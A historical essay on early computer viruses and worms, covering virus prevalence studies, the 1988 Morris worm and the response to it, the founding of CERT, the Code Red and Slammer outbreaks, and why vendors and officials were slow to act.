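An organization's size alone could produce the same disagreement. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992), Kephart and White calculated an organization's chance of seeing any virus in a year if viruses entered at a rate of 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs a year. The chance was about 4 percent with 100 PCs, 34 percent with 1,000, and 98.5 percent with 10,000. Managers at a small firm and a large corporation could therefore report opposite experiences even if their risk per machine was the same.

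### What IBM measured

IBM's researchers avoided this problem by recording incidents as they happened in a fixed group of several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. In the last quarter of 1991, about 0.1 percent of the machines caught a virus from outside. Kephart and White had collected more than 700 viruses, but only 15 to 20 percent had ever appeared in an incident, most of those only once or twice. Two viruses, Stoned and Jerusalem, caused 34 percent of the incidents that year. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), they attributed the scarcity of most viruses partly to the epidemic threshold.

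The research firm Dataquest surveyed organizations about whether they had seen a virus, and the *New York Times* reported the result as if 63 percent of 600,000 individual users had seen one. Kephart and White said such newspaper reports made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

We can't use their figures to work out how common viruses were in 1988, because the detailed records start later. The companies in the sample also differed from most homes and universities in that they used antivirus software, trained their staff and reported infections centrally. These measures reduced the average incident from 3.4 PCs, when the companies were first introducing them, to 1.6 in 1991.

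In 1995, well-prepared organizations still had about one virus incident per 1,000 PCs each quarter. Brain had nearly disappeared, mainly because PCs now started from hard disks, which it couldn't infect. Jerusalem had become rare because Windows often wouldn't start on an infected machine, so users had to remove the virus whether or not they knew it was there. White, Kephart and Chess, who worked for a company that made antivirus software, concluded that such software had played no major part in these worldwide changes.

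Almost all of these measurements concern viruses that people carried on disks, and those viruses took months or years to become common. White, Kephart and Chess noted that the few outbreaks of programs designed for worldwide networks had been rapid and large, and were over in hours or days. The low, steady rate of floppy disk infections was therefore poor evidence of how a program could spread on the Internet.

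## How did the Morris worm of 1988 change official opinion?

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet. By the next morning it had disrupted computers at universities, military sites and government laboratories across the United States. It destroyed no files, and most sites were rid of it within three days, but it led to an agreement that four years of warnings about viruses had not. Six days after the release, officials from the Pentagon, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies met with university researchers in Baltimore, and everyone there agreed that the country needed a center to handle such emergencies.

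### How the worm got in

The worm first placed a 99-line program on a new machine, which compiled and ran it. That program then fetched the main part of the worm from the machine that had sent it. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, describes several ways in which the worm got its first foothold:

- The mail program, sendmail, had a debugging option that let a sender name a command as the recipient of a message. The worm mailed itself to a command that would run it.
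- The finger service, which gave out information about users, set aside 512 bytes for each request and did not check the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess made a VAX computer run instructions hidden in the request.
- Users could list other machines from which they could log in without a password. The worm tried the machines it found on such lists.
- The worm guessed passwords. It tried each user's name forwards, backwards and doubled, then 432 words of its own, then the computer's dictionary. At some sites this method broke more than half the passwords.

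The worm ran under the name of an ordinary system program, deleted its files from the disk, and regularly replaced itself with a fresh copy so that no single process ran for long. It contained no instructions to damage anything.

### Why one copy in seven was too many

One copy per machine is enough to spread a worm, and extra copies slow the machine down and make the worm easier to notice. Each new copy therefore tried to contact any other copy on the same machine. If it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, was supposed to quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running. Spafford suggested that Morris included this exception to defeat administrators who might set up a fake worm to make real ones quit.

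If the check otherwise worked perfectly, about one in seven of the copies that reached a machine would stay for good. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or one every two minutes. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 copies would have stayed. A user's program that shared the processor equally with 32 busy copies would get 1/33 of its time, so a one-minute job would take 33 minutes.

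The permanent copies also produced more permanent copies. If a copy could reach H infected machines, it would leave about H/7 permanent copies on them. If H is 70, one copy leaves about ten, and those ten leave about 100. Whenever H is more than seven, each generation is larger than the last. This growth would continue even after the worm ran out of clean machines, because it could keep adding copies to infected ones.

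Faults in the worm's check for other copies also seem to have contributed a great deal to the overload, though Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was the likely main cause. At the University of Utah, the load average (roughly, the number of programs running or waiting to run) reached 100 within about an hour of infection. For the rule alone to leave 100 permanent copies, about 700 would have had to arrive in that hour, one every five seconds. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes serious faults in the check. A copy that lost the coin toss kept working through password guesses before it quit. The check also tended to fail when several copies started within seconds of each other or the machine was slow, so it was least reliable on machines that were already overloaded.

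### The response, hour by hour

The exact time of release is uncertain. Somebody at Cornell had been testing the mail attack since 19 October. A copy ran there just after 5 p.m. on 2 November, but that may have been a last test. Cornell's investigators later put the release after 7:26 p.m. By 9 p.m. Eastern time the worm had reached Stanford.

The worm entered a machine at Berkeley at 10:04 p.m., and two programmers, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley, soon noticed the unusual load. By 11:40 p.m. the Berkeley group knew that it was using mail and trusted logins. At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais noticed it the same evening but thought it was a local program out of control. His group killed the stray processes and went out for dinner. When they realized it was a worm, they disconnected the laboratory from the campus network.

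At about 2:30 a.m. on Thursday, Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center posted the first public alarm: "We are under attack." Keith Bostic of Berkeley followed with a fix just before 6 a.m. He told administrators how to turn off the debugging option in sendmail and advised them to rename their compiler and linker, which the worm needed to build itself on a new machine. Renaming them was especially useful because it worked whichever way the worm got in.

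Clifford Stoll of Harvard called the National Computer Security Center at 6:45 a.m. A minute later he sent his own warning, *Virus on the Arpanet* (Stoll, 1988), in which he guessed that the worm had hit well over 50 sites.

At Purdue University, Eugene Spafford found at 7:30 that the machines were too overloaded to display his mail, including a message with Bostic's fix. He blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. He read the message at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had heard nothing about the worm. His email did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

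The finger attack took longer to deal with, mainly because people could not pass on what they knew. Three groups separately worked out how it operated within eleven hours. Edward Wang at Berkeley did so at about 8 a.m. on Thursday and mailed his explanation to Karels, who did not read it until the crisis was over. That afternoon, machines at Purdue that already had the sendmail fix became infected again. Two Purdue programmers found the explanation at about 6 p.m., but a mail error kept their message from leaving the university. Bill Sommerfeld at MIT also found it, confirmed it with a harmless program that sent back the word "Bozo!", and telephoned Berkeley.

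Berkeley posted a fix for finger that night. Purdue confirmed that sites could defend themselves even more simply by creating a directory named "sh" where the worm would otherwise put a file of that name. By 9 a.m. on Friday, teams at MIT and Berkeley had each translated the worm back into a readable program. Most sites were clean by that evening, although network monitors recorded occasional infection attempts until early December.

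### Why disconnecting slowed the cure

Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran Milnet, the military's unclassified network, blocked mail between Milnet and the ARPANET from 11:30 a.m. on Thursday until 11 a.m. on Friday. Its monitoring center had not noticed the worm, because the traffic looked routine.

Disconnecting completely was a sensible choice for a single site, and Eichin and Rochlis rated it very effective. Some sites turned off only their mail, which was a poor choice because the worm could still get in by other routes. Both measures also hurt other sites, since the fixes travelled by mail and often passed through other people's machines. A major relay computer was down for most of the crisis, and some important messages were delayed by as much as 20 hours. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert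 on site, received contradictory advice and did not get its first fix until Thursday evening. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, so they could compare results throughout.

The most serious disruption was to a warning sent on Morris's behalf. Morris had telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, and at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists. "There may be a virus loose on the internet," he wrote, and gave three steps to stop it. One was to repair or turn off the finger service. Wang discovered the worm's attack on that service more than four hours later.

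The message got stuck at the relay computer. It reached MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, more than 50 hours after Sudduth sent it, according to the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce. They put the delay at about 26 hours, apparently because they lost a day in the subtraction. Prompt delivery might not have helped much. A busy administrator could easily have ignored the message, because Sudduth had disguised the sender's address and ended by hoping that it was all a hoax.

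### The figure of 6,000 machines

Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers. The number comes from an interview that James Bruce and Jeff Schiller of MIT gave to a Boston television crew on Thursday evening. They said that the Internet had 60,000 host computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied the 10 percent to the whole Internet and got 6,000. Some explained the arithmetic, but others just wrote that the worm had hit "at least 6,000 machines". Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with both men, called the 10 percent "a pure guess".

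Even if the guess was right for MIT, it might not hold elsewhere, because the worm could run on only two kinds of computer and other sites had different mixes of machines. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 percent of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. But according to a message from Stanford, the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, about 2,500 of them, which alone would account for nearly all of the 3,000. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "thousands."

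The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure is too low, because Ames reported losses of $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported $100,000. An association of computer security companies claimed $96 million, which would be $16,000 a machine even if the worm had infected 6,000. Cornell's investigators called the association's figure "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving".

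Most of the loss was staff time, and the hours a site spent depended little on how many of its machines the worm had affected. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory spent about 500 hours dealing with the worm, which attacked one or two of its computers, while a laboratory at SRI International spent about three hours.

### Why this outbreak persuaded officials

Earlier outbreaks had mostly been handled by the institutions they affected. Lehigh University had dealt with its students' disks, and IBM had cleared the Christmas Tree program from its own network. There may have been a closer precedent in 1980. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (McJones, 2019) quotes Paul Winalski's recollection that he accidentally brought down the Digital Equipment Corporation's internal engineering network with a worm that year. Winalski says that a manager there told Morris the story when Morris was a summer intern.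 Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, Morris is the only person known to have learned from that accident.

The Internet had no single owner who could remove the worm quietly. The worm disrupted nuclear weapons laboratories, NASA, the Army and the Navy on the same night, so the agencies that funded the network had to deal with the problem themselves. Programmers at the Naval Ocean Systems Command in San Diego were still working on it more than 19 hours after the attack.

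The victims also included the people officials would normally have asked for help. Berkeley had written the vulnerable software, and MIT and SRI employed some of the country's best programmers. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) acknowledge that an "old boy network" of university computer scientists, rather than government staff, had analyzed and removed the worm. Officials had learned that they depended on volunteers who reached each other through personal contacts. Their first recommendation, in a memorandum dated 14 November, was to set up a coordination center. DARPA and Carnegie Mellon agreed to create CERT the same day.

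News coverage added pressure. About ten television crews and 25 reporters came to a press conference at MIT on Friday, but they were disappointed to find that the worm had done nothing they could film. John Markoff's first story in the *New York Times*, which circulated together with Stoll's message, quoted a security manager at Livermore as saying, "The cost is going to be staggering." Livermore later estimated its own loss at $100,000. But publicity cannot be the main explanation, because viruses had been on the cover of *Time* only weeks earlier and no response team had followed.

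The *Times* named Morris on Saturday. His father, the Robert Morris who had won at Darwin, was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center. When the Center met to discuss the worm three days later, the public already knew that its chief scientist's son had probably written it. There is no evidence that this changed what anyone decided. Knowing who wrote a program was not enough to make officials act, either. They had not acted on the Brain virus, even though the people who wrote it had put their shop's telephone number in the code.

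The most convincing explanation is that many machines failed at once on a network the government paid for, but two facts complicate it. First, the congressional request that led to GAO's report on the worm is dated 14 October 1988, more than two weeks before the worm, so at least one congressman was already interested in the subject. Second, on 29 November an intruder broke into a Milnet computer, and the Defense Department again cut the link to the ARPANET. Spafford says this second scare, so soon after the worm, helped prompt DARPA to establish CERT. If the agreement of 14 November is dated correctly, though, the break-in can only have hurried along a decision DARPA had already made.

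### The Cornell report and the trial

Cornell appointed a commission to investigate. It reported to the provost in February 1989, but the university withheld the findings for six weeks at the request of both the prosecutors and Morris's lawyer. The university's newspaper then published a summary of the report, which circulated online (Comer, 1989).

The Cornell commission concluded that Morris had worked alone and had probably meant the worm to spread widely but not to destroy data. It found no evidence that he meant the worm to multiply out of control. The commission called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and found that he had made only minimal efforts to stop the worm. It also thought that many students could have written such a program. On his lawyer's advice, Morris declined to be interviewed, so the findings about his intentions rest on his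 computer files, telephone records and other people's accounts. Cornell also had a reputation to protect, although blaming one of its students would not obviously have helped.

Prosecutors used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 against Morris. GAO had warned in June 1989 that the act was untested in cases of this kind, that it left important terms undefined, and that the technical evidence might make a conviction difficult. The relevant section applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby causes losses of at least $1,000 in a year. As worded, "intentionally" describes the access and not the loss, which mattered because Morris had apparently done far more damage than he planned.

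The jury convicted Morris, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. He was the first person tried under the act, according to *The Morris Worm* (Kelty, 2010). The offense carried up to five years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The commission had found that many computer scientists wanted a punishment that would not ruin his career, and the sentence was close to that.

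### Did Morris do harm or a service?

Some people thought Morris deserved a reward and the software companies a penalty. Geoffrey Goodfellow, who ran a communications company, told the *Times* that "we deserved it". Their view had some merit, because several people had told Berkeley about the sendmail debugging option years before, and it was still on by default in the next version of the software. Those private reports had failed, but the worm prompted Berkeley to publish a repair within hours.

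Kelty takes a milder version of this view. Computer scientists now routinely demonstrate security flaws in public to force repairs, and Kelty thinks Morris looks more like an incompetent member of that tradition than a criminal. But these researchers mostly publish papers, as Kelty acknowledges, and do not release working attacks on other people's computers.

Reynolds objected to defending the worm as a way to expose security holes, since nobody needs to "disrupt the entire world in order to report a problem". The Cornell commission compared this defense to excusing a burglar for making people think about locks. Spafford thought it made little sense to blame sites for the holes, because many had bought complete systems without the source code and had no one who could repair them. More than a month after the worm, several companies still had not supplied fixes for sendmail and finger, according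 to GAO.

The worm was built to hide, which is the hardest fact for Morris's defenders to answer. An anonymous caller who said he knew the author told the *Times* that the program was supposed to live secretly on the network and copy itself slowly. If it had worked, nobody would have noticed the security holes or repaired them. Morris deserves little credit for the public benefit, because it came from his mistake. On 30 November 1988, an advisory panel to the National Science Foundation also rejected the excuse that the harm was accidental, declaring that disrupting a network was unethical whether someone did it on purpose or through negligence.

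The seriousness of the harm depends partly on what one counts. On that Thursday, people whose computers the worm could not infect still lost their mail, and repairs arrived late because so many other sites had disconnected. These effects count against Kelty's argument that the total risk from a worm is just the risk to one computer multiplied by the number of computers, with no special risk to the network as a whole.

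Morris had no good alternative, however. The Cornell commission found it "hard to fault him" for not reporting the flaws, because computer scientists disagreed about whether reporting them was responsible and his teachers had given him no clear guidance. The authorities gave no clearer guidance after the worm. On 9 November a Purdue programmer, Rich Kulawiec, offered colleagues a partly decoded copy of it. The National Computer Security Center telephoned several people at Purdue to have the copy removed, the matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the Center was worrying about the wrong thing, since any infected site could easily have produced the same file. But they kept their own, more readable version private, because a vandal could have added one destructive line and released the worm again.

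## How long did it take for recognition to bring protection?

Within a year of the Morris worm, the United States had two response centers, a congressional audit, an official guide to viruses and two bills before Congress. But no agency could force a software company to fix a flaw or a site to install the fix. In 2001 and 2003, when the Internet connected far more computers, worms spread through the same kind of programming mistake that the Morris worm had exploited in the finger service.

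### What the first year produced

More than 75 people, according to GAO, met in Baltimore on 8 November 1988, but they could only make recommendations. Besides a coordination center, they wanted standards and training for system managers, many of whom had not understood that a program was attacking their machines. The National Computer Security Center, which hosted the meeting, was badly placed to provide either. It was part of the NSA, which was responsible for classified information, and the worm had spread on unclassified networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was responsible for guidelines for unclassified federal computers, and universities were responsible for their own computers.

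CERT started with "a handshake agreement" between DARPA and the Software Engineering Institute, as Slayton and Clarke (2020) recount in *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of incident response teams. Its first call came on the night of the announcement. By the end of that week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff had no computer security experience. One of them, Mark Zajicek, answered the phone, took notes and handed them to colleagues with technical knowledge.

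CERT could coordinate sites in an emergency, pass on news of flaws and repairs, and encourage precautions, but it could not compel anyone to act. A series of break-ins in November and December 1988 showed why this limit mattered. Intruders entered several sites through a flaw in FTPD, a program that transfers files between sites, although Berkeley had sent out a repair in October. MITRE had installed the repair on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders entered. Lawrence Livermore had installed it on the machines that ran Berkeley's software, but the vendor of its other machines had not released a repair. A response team could have warned both laboratories, but it could not have made MITRE finish installing the repair or made the vendor release one sooner.

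Vendors had practical reasons for being slow to repair flaws. Officials at one large company told GAO that a single flaw could require about 12 different repairs, because the company sold several kinds of computer, each with several versions of Unix. It had to test each repair for new flaws, it did not know who all its customers were, and reaching thousands of them could cost millions of dollars. Some vendors held repairs for the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months.

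GAO released its report in July 1989 at a House hearing, which the Los Angeles Times covered under the headline *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. The report's only recommendation was that the White House science office create an interagency group to set security policy for the whole Internet, including a policy on repairs. The office did not intend to do so, and GAO closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented".

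NIST published its guide, *Computer Viruses and Related Threats*, in August 1989. It advised managers on training users, controlling what software they installed, watching for trouble and planning for recovery. The guide was for organizations that used computers and put no obligation on computer makers.

The two bills targeted people who wrote or spread viruses. The Computer Virus Eradication Act would have made it a crime to insert commands into a program knowing that they might cause loss, or to give such a program to someone who didn't know about the commands. The Computer Protection Act covered deliberate sabotage of hardware or software. Both would have let victims sue. The 1986 act was unclear, and GAO could not tell whether sending a virus by e-mail counted as "unauthorized access" under it, or whether merely slowing a computer counted as preventing its use. Neither bill became law.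 Morris's conviction in 1990 showed that prosecutors could sometimes manage without them, and in 1994 Congress amended the 1986 act to cover harmful programs more directly. Even if both bills had passed, vendors could have kept selling software with the same flaws.

### What *Computers at Risk* asked for

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) went further, because it dealt with how companies built and sold software. The Council advises the government on science and technology, and its committee made recommendations in six areas, which the report's executive summary sets out:

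- a published set of generally accepted security principles, covering the design, use and management of systems
- immediate steps by vendors and users, including emergency response teams and systems shipped "with security features turned on"
- a central record of incidents, with education and training
- clearer and perhaps looser limits on exporting secure systems and encryption
- a comprehensive research program
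- a private, non-profit Information Security Foundation to do much of this work, preferably with a charter from Congress

The plan centered on the Foundation, which would have written the principles and developed ways to test products against them, giving buyers a basis for choosing. Nobody set it up. NIST published a list of security principles in 1996, but again only as guidance. The advice to ship systems with their protections switched on had little effect on the largest vendor for another decade.

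Response teams were the part of this protection that flourished. CERT and ten other teams formed a network in 1990, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. By September 1996 it had 59 members, 42 of them American, according to Slayton and Clarke. The network helped people find someone they trusted at another site. Before it existed, teams had analyzed the WANK worm of October 1989 independently, and small errors kept them from realizing that they were all looking at the same program.

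Coordination was still slow. In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread around the world faster than any previous virus, and FIRST took almost four days to collect and summarize its members' reports. A year later, Jack Brock, who had directed GAO's 1989 report, testified about ILOVEYOU to a Senate subcommittee. The subtitle of Brock (2000), *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, called for "Improved Alert and Coordination Capabilities", much as his team had eleven years earlier.

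### Code Red

Morris exploited a buffer overflow in the finger service, a flaw that can cause a computer to run the excess part of an overlong input. On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later.

The Code Red worm began exploiting the flaw on 12 July. It used a random number generator to choose which addresses to attack, but every copy started the generator from the same value. Each copy therefore tried the same addresses in the same order, and the worm spread slowly. A version without that mistake appeared on 19 July.

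To measure what followed, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, watched blocks of Internet addresses, the largest of which held one in every 256. An infected machine tried about 11 random addresses a second, so it would hit the largest block every 23 seconds on average. They counted a machine as infected once it had tried to contact at least two nonexistent computers. In less than 14 hours they counted 359,104 infected addresses, with more than 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak.

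The number of infected addresses only approximates the number of infected machines. Service providers often give a customer a new address, which makes a count over a long period too high. In August the researchers saw two million infected addresses over two weeks but never more than about 143,000 active in any ten minutes. Machines that share one address make the count too low. The researchers considered address counts usable for periods of up to 24 hours, so the usual figure of about 359,000 machines is a fair estimate for the first day.

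The patch had been available for 23 days when the improved version of the worm appeared, and people were slow to install it even afterwards. Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the infected machines each day. In late July the share with the patch rose by only about 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The share climbed from 32 to 64 percent only when the worm returned. The researchers complained that it seemed to take "a global, catastrophic incident" to make people respond to a known threat.

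Many victims may not have known there was anything to repair. Infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Companies leave web servers on overnight, so the researchers suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers running a web server without the user's knowledge. The National Research Council's advice about safe settings would have helped these people more than another warning.

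### Slammer

Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday, 25 January 2003, by exploiting a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software. Security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw the previous July, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public.

The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before it could send itself. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

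Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, which would have taken Slammer less than two and a half minutes at its initial speed. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for the same network connections. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

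That figure is partly an inference. Slammer's random number generator had faults that kept some copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were watching, so they could not count infections directly in the first minutes. They could still estimate the total rate of attempts, and they recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they treat as a minimum. Ten minutes is therefore a good rough estimate.

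Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks. It disrupted cash machines at Bank of America and data-entry terminals at an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines canceled flights. Many sites blocked the traffic within an hour, which was fast by the standards of 1988, but by then the worm had reached nearly every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defenses could work at such speeds.

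### Why vendors had little reason to act earlier

CERT documented flaws and repairs, but Orman, looking back after fifteen years in *The Morris Worm* (2003), judged it "powerless to change the way the industry produces software". By then, CERT's database held at least 200 reports of buffer overflows, and researchers had written at least 80 papers on the problem, proposing new languages, automatic checks and changes to operating systems. Commercial software still had buffer overflows, so a lack of ideas was not the obstacle.

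Slayton and Clarke explain that producers had little incentive to pay for security because buyers could not easily judge how secure a product was. If two companies write similar web servers and one spends an extra six months removing flaws, the safer product looks the same to a buyer but costs more to make and arrives six months later. The National Research Council had recognized this problem in 1991. Strong demand for security came mainly from the military and from industries such as banking, and in its chapter on the proposed foundation the Council warned that vendors would respond to steady demand but could not be expected to lead.

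Most of the damage from a flaw also fell on people other than the software's vendor and the users of the infected computers. The Council's executive summary compared a careless computer owner to "a polluting factory in a densely populated area". Office workers whose computers spread Code Red could often carry on working while the traffic crashed other people's routers and printers.

Some protection arrived in the 1990s, but it was mostly added around the software rather than built into it. Firewalls, which filter traffic between an organization and the Internet, had become essential by 1995. Orman thought they would have hindered the Morris worm, because an infected machine could not have connected back to the machine that had attacked it. The worm only partly explains why firewalls were developed, since several of the engineers who developed them were responding to earlier break-ins.

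### What changed at Microsoft in 2002

The Code Red and Nimda worms gave buyers evidence about the security of Microsoft's web server that they had lacked when they bought it. Nimda attacked the server in September 2001, and this was the server's second failure in three months. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look into replacing the server, so poor security had started to threaten Microsoft's sales.

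On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should fix the problems. The following month the company halted work on new Windows features while its developers took security training and searched existing code for flaws. Windows Server 2003, released in April 2003, generally did not include the web server unless an administrator chose to install it. In August 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default. *Computers at Risk* had recommended safe settings of this kind in 1991.

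The memo did not protect the software people already had. Slammer struck a year later through database software that Microsoft had released in 2000. The Blaster worm of August 2003 was more embarrassing for Microsoft because it exploited a buffer overflow that was also present in Windows Server 2003, which developers had just spent months checking. Orman, writing while Blaster was in the news, found vendors more aware of their responsibilities but thought this awareness had not reached all developers. Orman also noted that few universities taught students how to avoid such flaws.

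### The second delay in numbers

The second delay runs from 14 November 1988, when the first ended, until the main products were built differently. Its end is less definite, because a memo is a statement of intent and the products followed later.

| Clock stops at | Time since 14 November 1988 |
|---|---|
| Gates's memo, 15 January 2002 | 13 years 2 months |
| Windows Server 2003, April 2003 | about 14 years 5 months |
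| Firewall on by default in Windows XP, August 2004 | about 15 years 9 months |

The usual figure of about 13 years is therefore the shortest of the three, and it measures the time until the largest vendor changed its priorities, not until users were safe. The two delays total a little over 17 years, counted from Cohen's warning in September 1984.

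## Why did recognition take so long?

The four years between Cohen's warning and the founding of CERT are harder to excuse than the 35 years before them. By 1984 Cohen had tested the danger and published his results, whereas for most of the earlier period self-copying programs had harmed almost nobody. People have offered at least six explanations for the delay, but none accounts for both periods equally well.

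### Few machines were within reach

There was little threat to recognize while few machines could exchange programs. If this caused the delay, concern should have grown with the number of machines a copy could reach, and it roughly did. The Internet had about 300 times as many hosts just after CERT opened as in 1982. When machines rarely share programs, viruses also fall below the epidemic threshold. In White, Kephart and Chess's simulation of 100 machines just below that threshold, outbreaks stayed very small and all died out.

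But a hostile program doesn't need a network. ANIMAL crossed the country on tape, and Cohen took over a single shared computer. By 1984 Cohen had also written a virus for the IBM PC and the Radio Shack TRS-80, in about four hours and 100 lines of Basic, a language for beginners. Within a few years, Brain was spreading between unconnected PCs. The shortage of machines explains the lack of concern in the 1970s well, but it was no longer a good reason by 1987.

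### Self-copying looked like a tool, a game or a proof

Von Neumann, the Darwin players and the Xerox researchers all had goals other than security. Application Configured Computers' *Front-End Anti-Viral Detection Mechanisms Using Replicating/Self-Replicating Software* (1989), a contractor's report for the US missile defense program, adds a commercial example. The operating system of NCR's 100 series computers copied itself over older versions, which spared administrators a thankless job. According to the report, research at Xerox tailed off because experimenters had trouble finding uses for such programs. Its history is a bit loose (it calls Darwin, the 1961 Bell Labs game, Core Wars), but the point is plausible, and people who drop a subject as useless seldom go on to ask who might abuse it.

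Some people who found self-copying useful also saw its danger, which suggests that this attitude wasn't the main obstacle. Walker used PERVADE to distribute a game and says he warned site managers about hostile imitators. The contractor's Watchdog program is an even better example, because it fought viruses by behaving a lot like one. The contractor demonstrated it in Huntsville, Alabama, in October 1989, less than a year after the Morris worm. Watchdog searched a computer for program files and attached a smaller program, Paranoia, to each one. Whenever somebody ran a file, Paranoia checked whether it had changed and, if it had, sent a warning by e-mail and stopped the file from running.

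The attitude helps explain why most of the inventors published no warnings. It can't explain why officials did so little after Cohen published his.

### Security rules protected secrets

American military computer security developed around protecting secrets. In 1979 Roger Schell, who had helped describe the self-copying compiler trap door, published an open warning in an Air Force journal. It began with an imaginary KGB officer announcing the biggest breakthrough in intelligence collection since the codebreaking of the Second World War. Schell evidently thought theft would get the Air Force's attention. The Bell-LaPadula rules also focused on protecting secrets, and they did not keep viruses out. Tinto described people who regarded viruses as an old problem under a new name.

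But specialists did have ways to think about tampering. Biba published his model in 1977, and Honeywell built controls of that kind into its SCOMP system. The NSA's virus article listed altering data and denying service alongside stealing secrets as the main types of attack.

*A First Generation Technical Viral Defense*, a 1987 essay by another NSA author, showed that even the secrecy rules could help. Nobody could write to a lower level, so a site could put its important programs on a level below everybody else's, where no ordinary user could change them. The programs had to be clean to begin with, because they could still infect one another.

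The larger weakness of this explanation is that most victims of the early viruses did not follow military rules. Many PCs lacked even basic access controls. Businesses did not ignore sabotage either. *Threats to Computer Systems* (1986), a report by the London consultancy Butler Cox, has a chapter on it, with headings for violence, theft, data corruption, jamming and logic bombs (hidden code that does damage when some condition is met). The chapter has no heading for viruses, although the report appeared 20 months after Cohen presented his paper.

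### The people who understood worked in secret

An NSA list of released articles dates *Computer Virus Infections* to fall 1985. Someone in government had a good understanding of viruses three years before CERT was founded, so ignorance alone can't explain the delay.

The 1987 essay gave practical defenses, and it won second prize in a competition. The NSA classified it Secret and did not release it until 2011. Its simplest defense was a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of a file:

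1. The security officer calculates the checksum of a clean program.
2. The officer stores the number where no virus can change it, if necessary on paper.
3. The computer later repeats the calculation. If the result differs, something has changed the program.

A stronger method used a pair of keys. The officer encrypts a program with a secret key and then destroys that key. Each time someone runs the program, the computer decrypts it with the matching public key. A virus can also decrypt the program and insert itself, but it cannot re-encrypt the result. The next time the computer decrypts that file, it gets gibberish.

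The essay described most of these methods as easy to implement. A few months later, in January 1988, Andrew Goldstein of Digital told a reporter that nobody really knew what to do about viruses. The NSA also kept quiet about its own experience. In an undated notice, it told staff that the name of any virus found in its systems was classified at least Secret.

Still, outsiders could have worked out most of what was kept secret. Thompson, Cohen and Dewdney had all published openly. The essay suggested counting how many processes had touched a piece of information, which Cohen also proposed, and Watchdog used a public checksum formula. The government's secret knowledge didn't prepare it for the Morris worm either, since university programmers had to take the worm apart. Secrecy probably deprived the public of an official statement that the threat was serious, which would have been harder to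 ignore than one from a graduate student.

### Nobody gained by looking

Looking for viruses took administrators time and could only turn up bad news. If that was what held people back, we would expect them to have refused even requests that took little effort, and to have changed their minds once ignorance began to hurt them. The administrators who turned Cohen down refused to share their logs even with the sensitive details removed, and IBM took viruses seriously only after Cascade infected its own site.

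Not everybody behaved this way. The managers of the Univac 1108 agreed in principle to Cohen's experiment within hours, and Lehigh University told other universities about its infection although it had nothing to gain. The incentives also changed after 1988. Antivirus companies profited when people went looking for viruses, and by 1992 some of them were greatly exaggerating the threat.

### Nobody had the job of acting

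Some senior people believed the warnings. Donald Latham, a former assistant secretary of defense, had run a Reagan administration program to improve computer security. In January 1988 he told McLellan, "The threat is more serious than most people think". Dennis Steinauer of the National Bureau of Standards also accepted the danger, but said the bureau preferred to work in areas where solutions existed.

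In 1987 Cohen asked the US National Science Foundation to fund research on countermeasures. He told Lemos that it turned him down because the subject was not "of current interest". Foundations reject most proposals, and only Cohen's account of this one is available. But he was in an awkward position if one agency would not act without a solution and another would not pay him to look for one.

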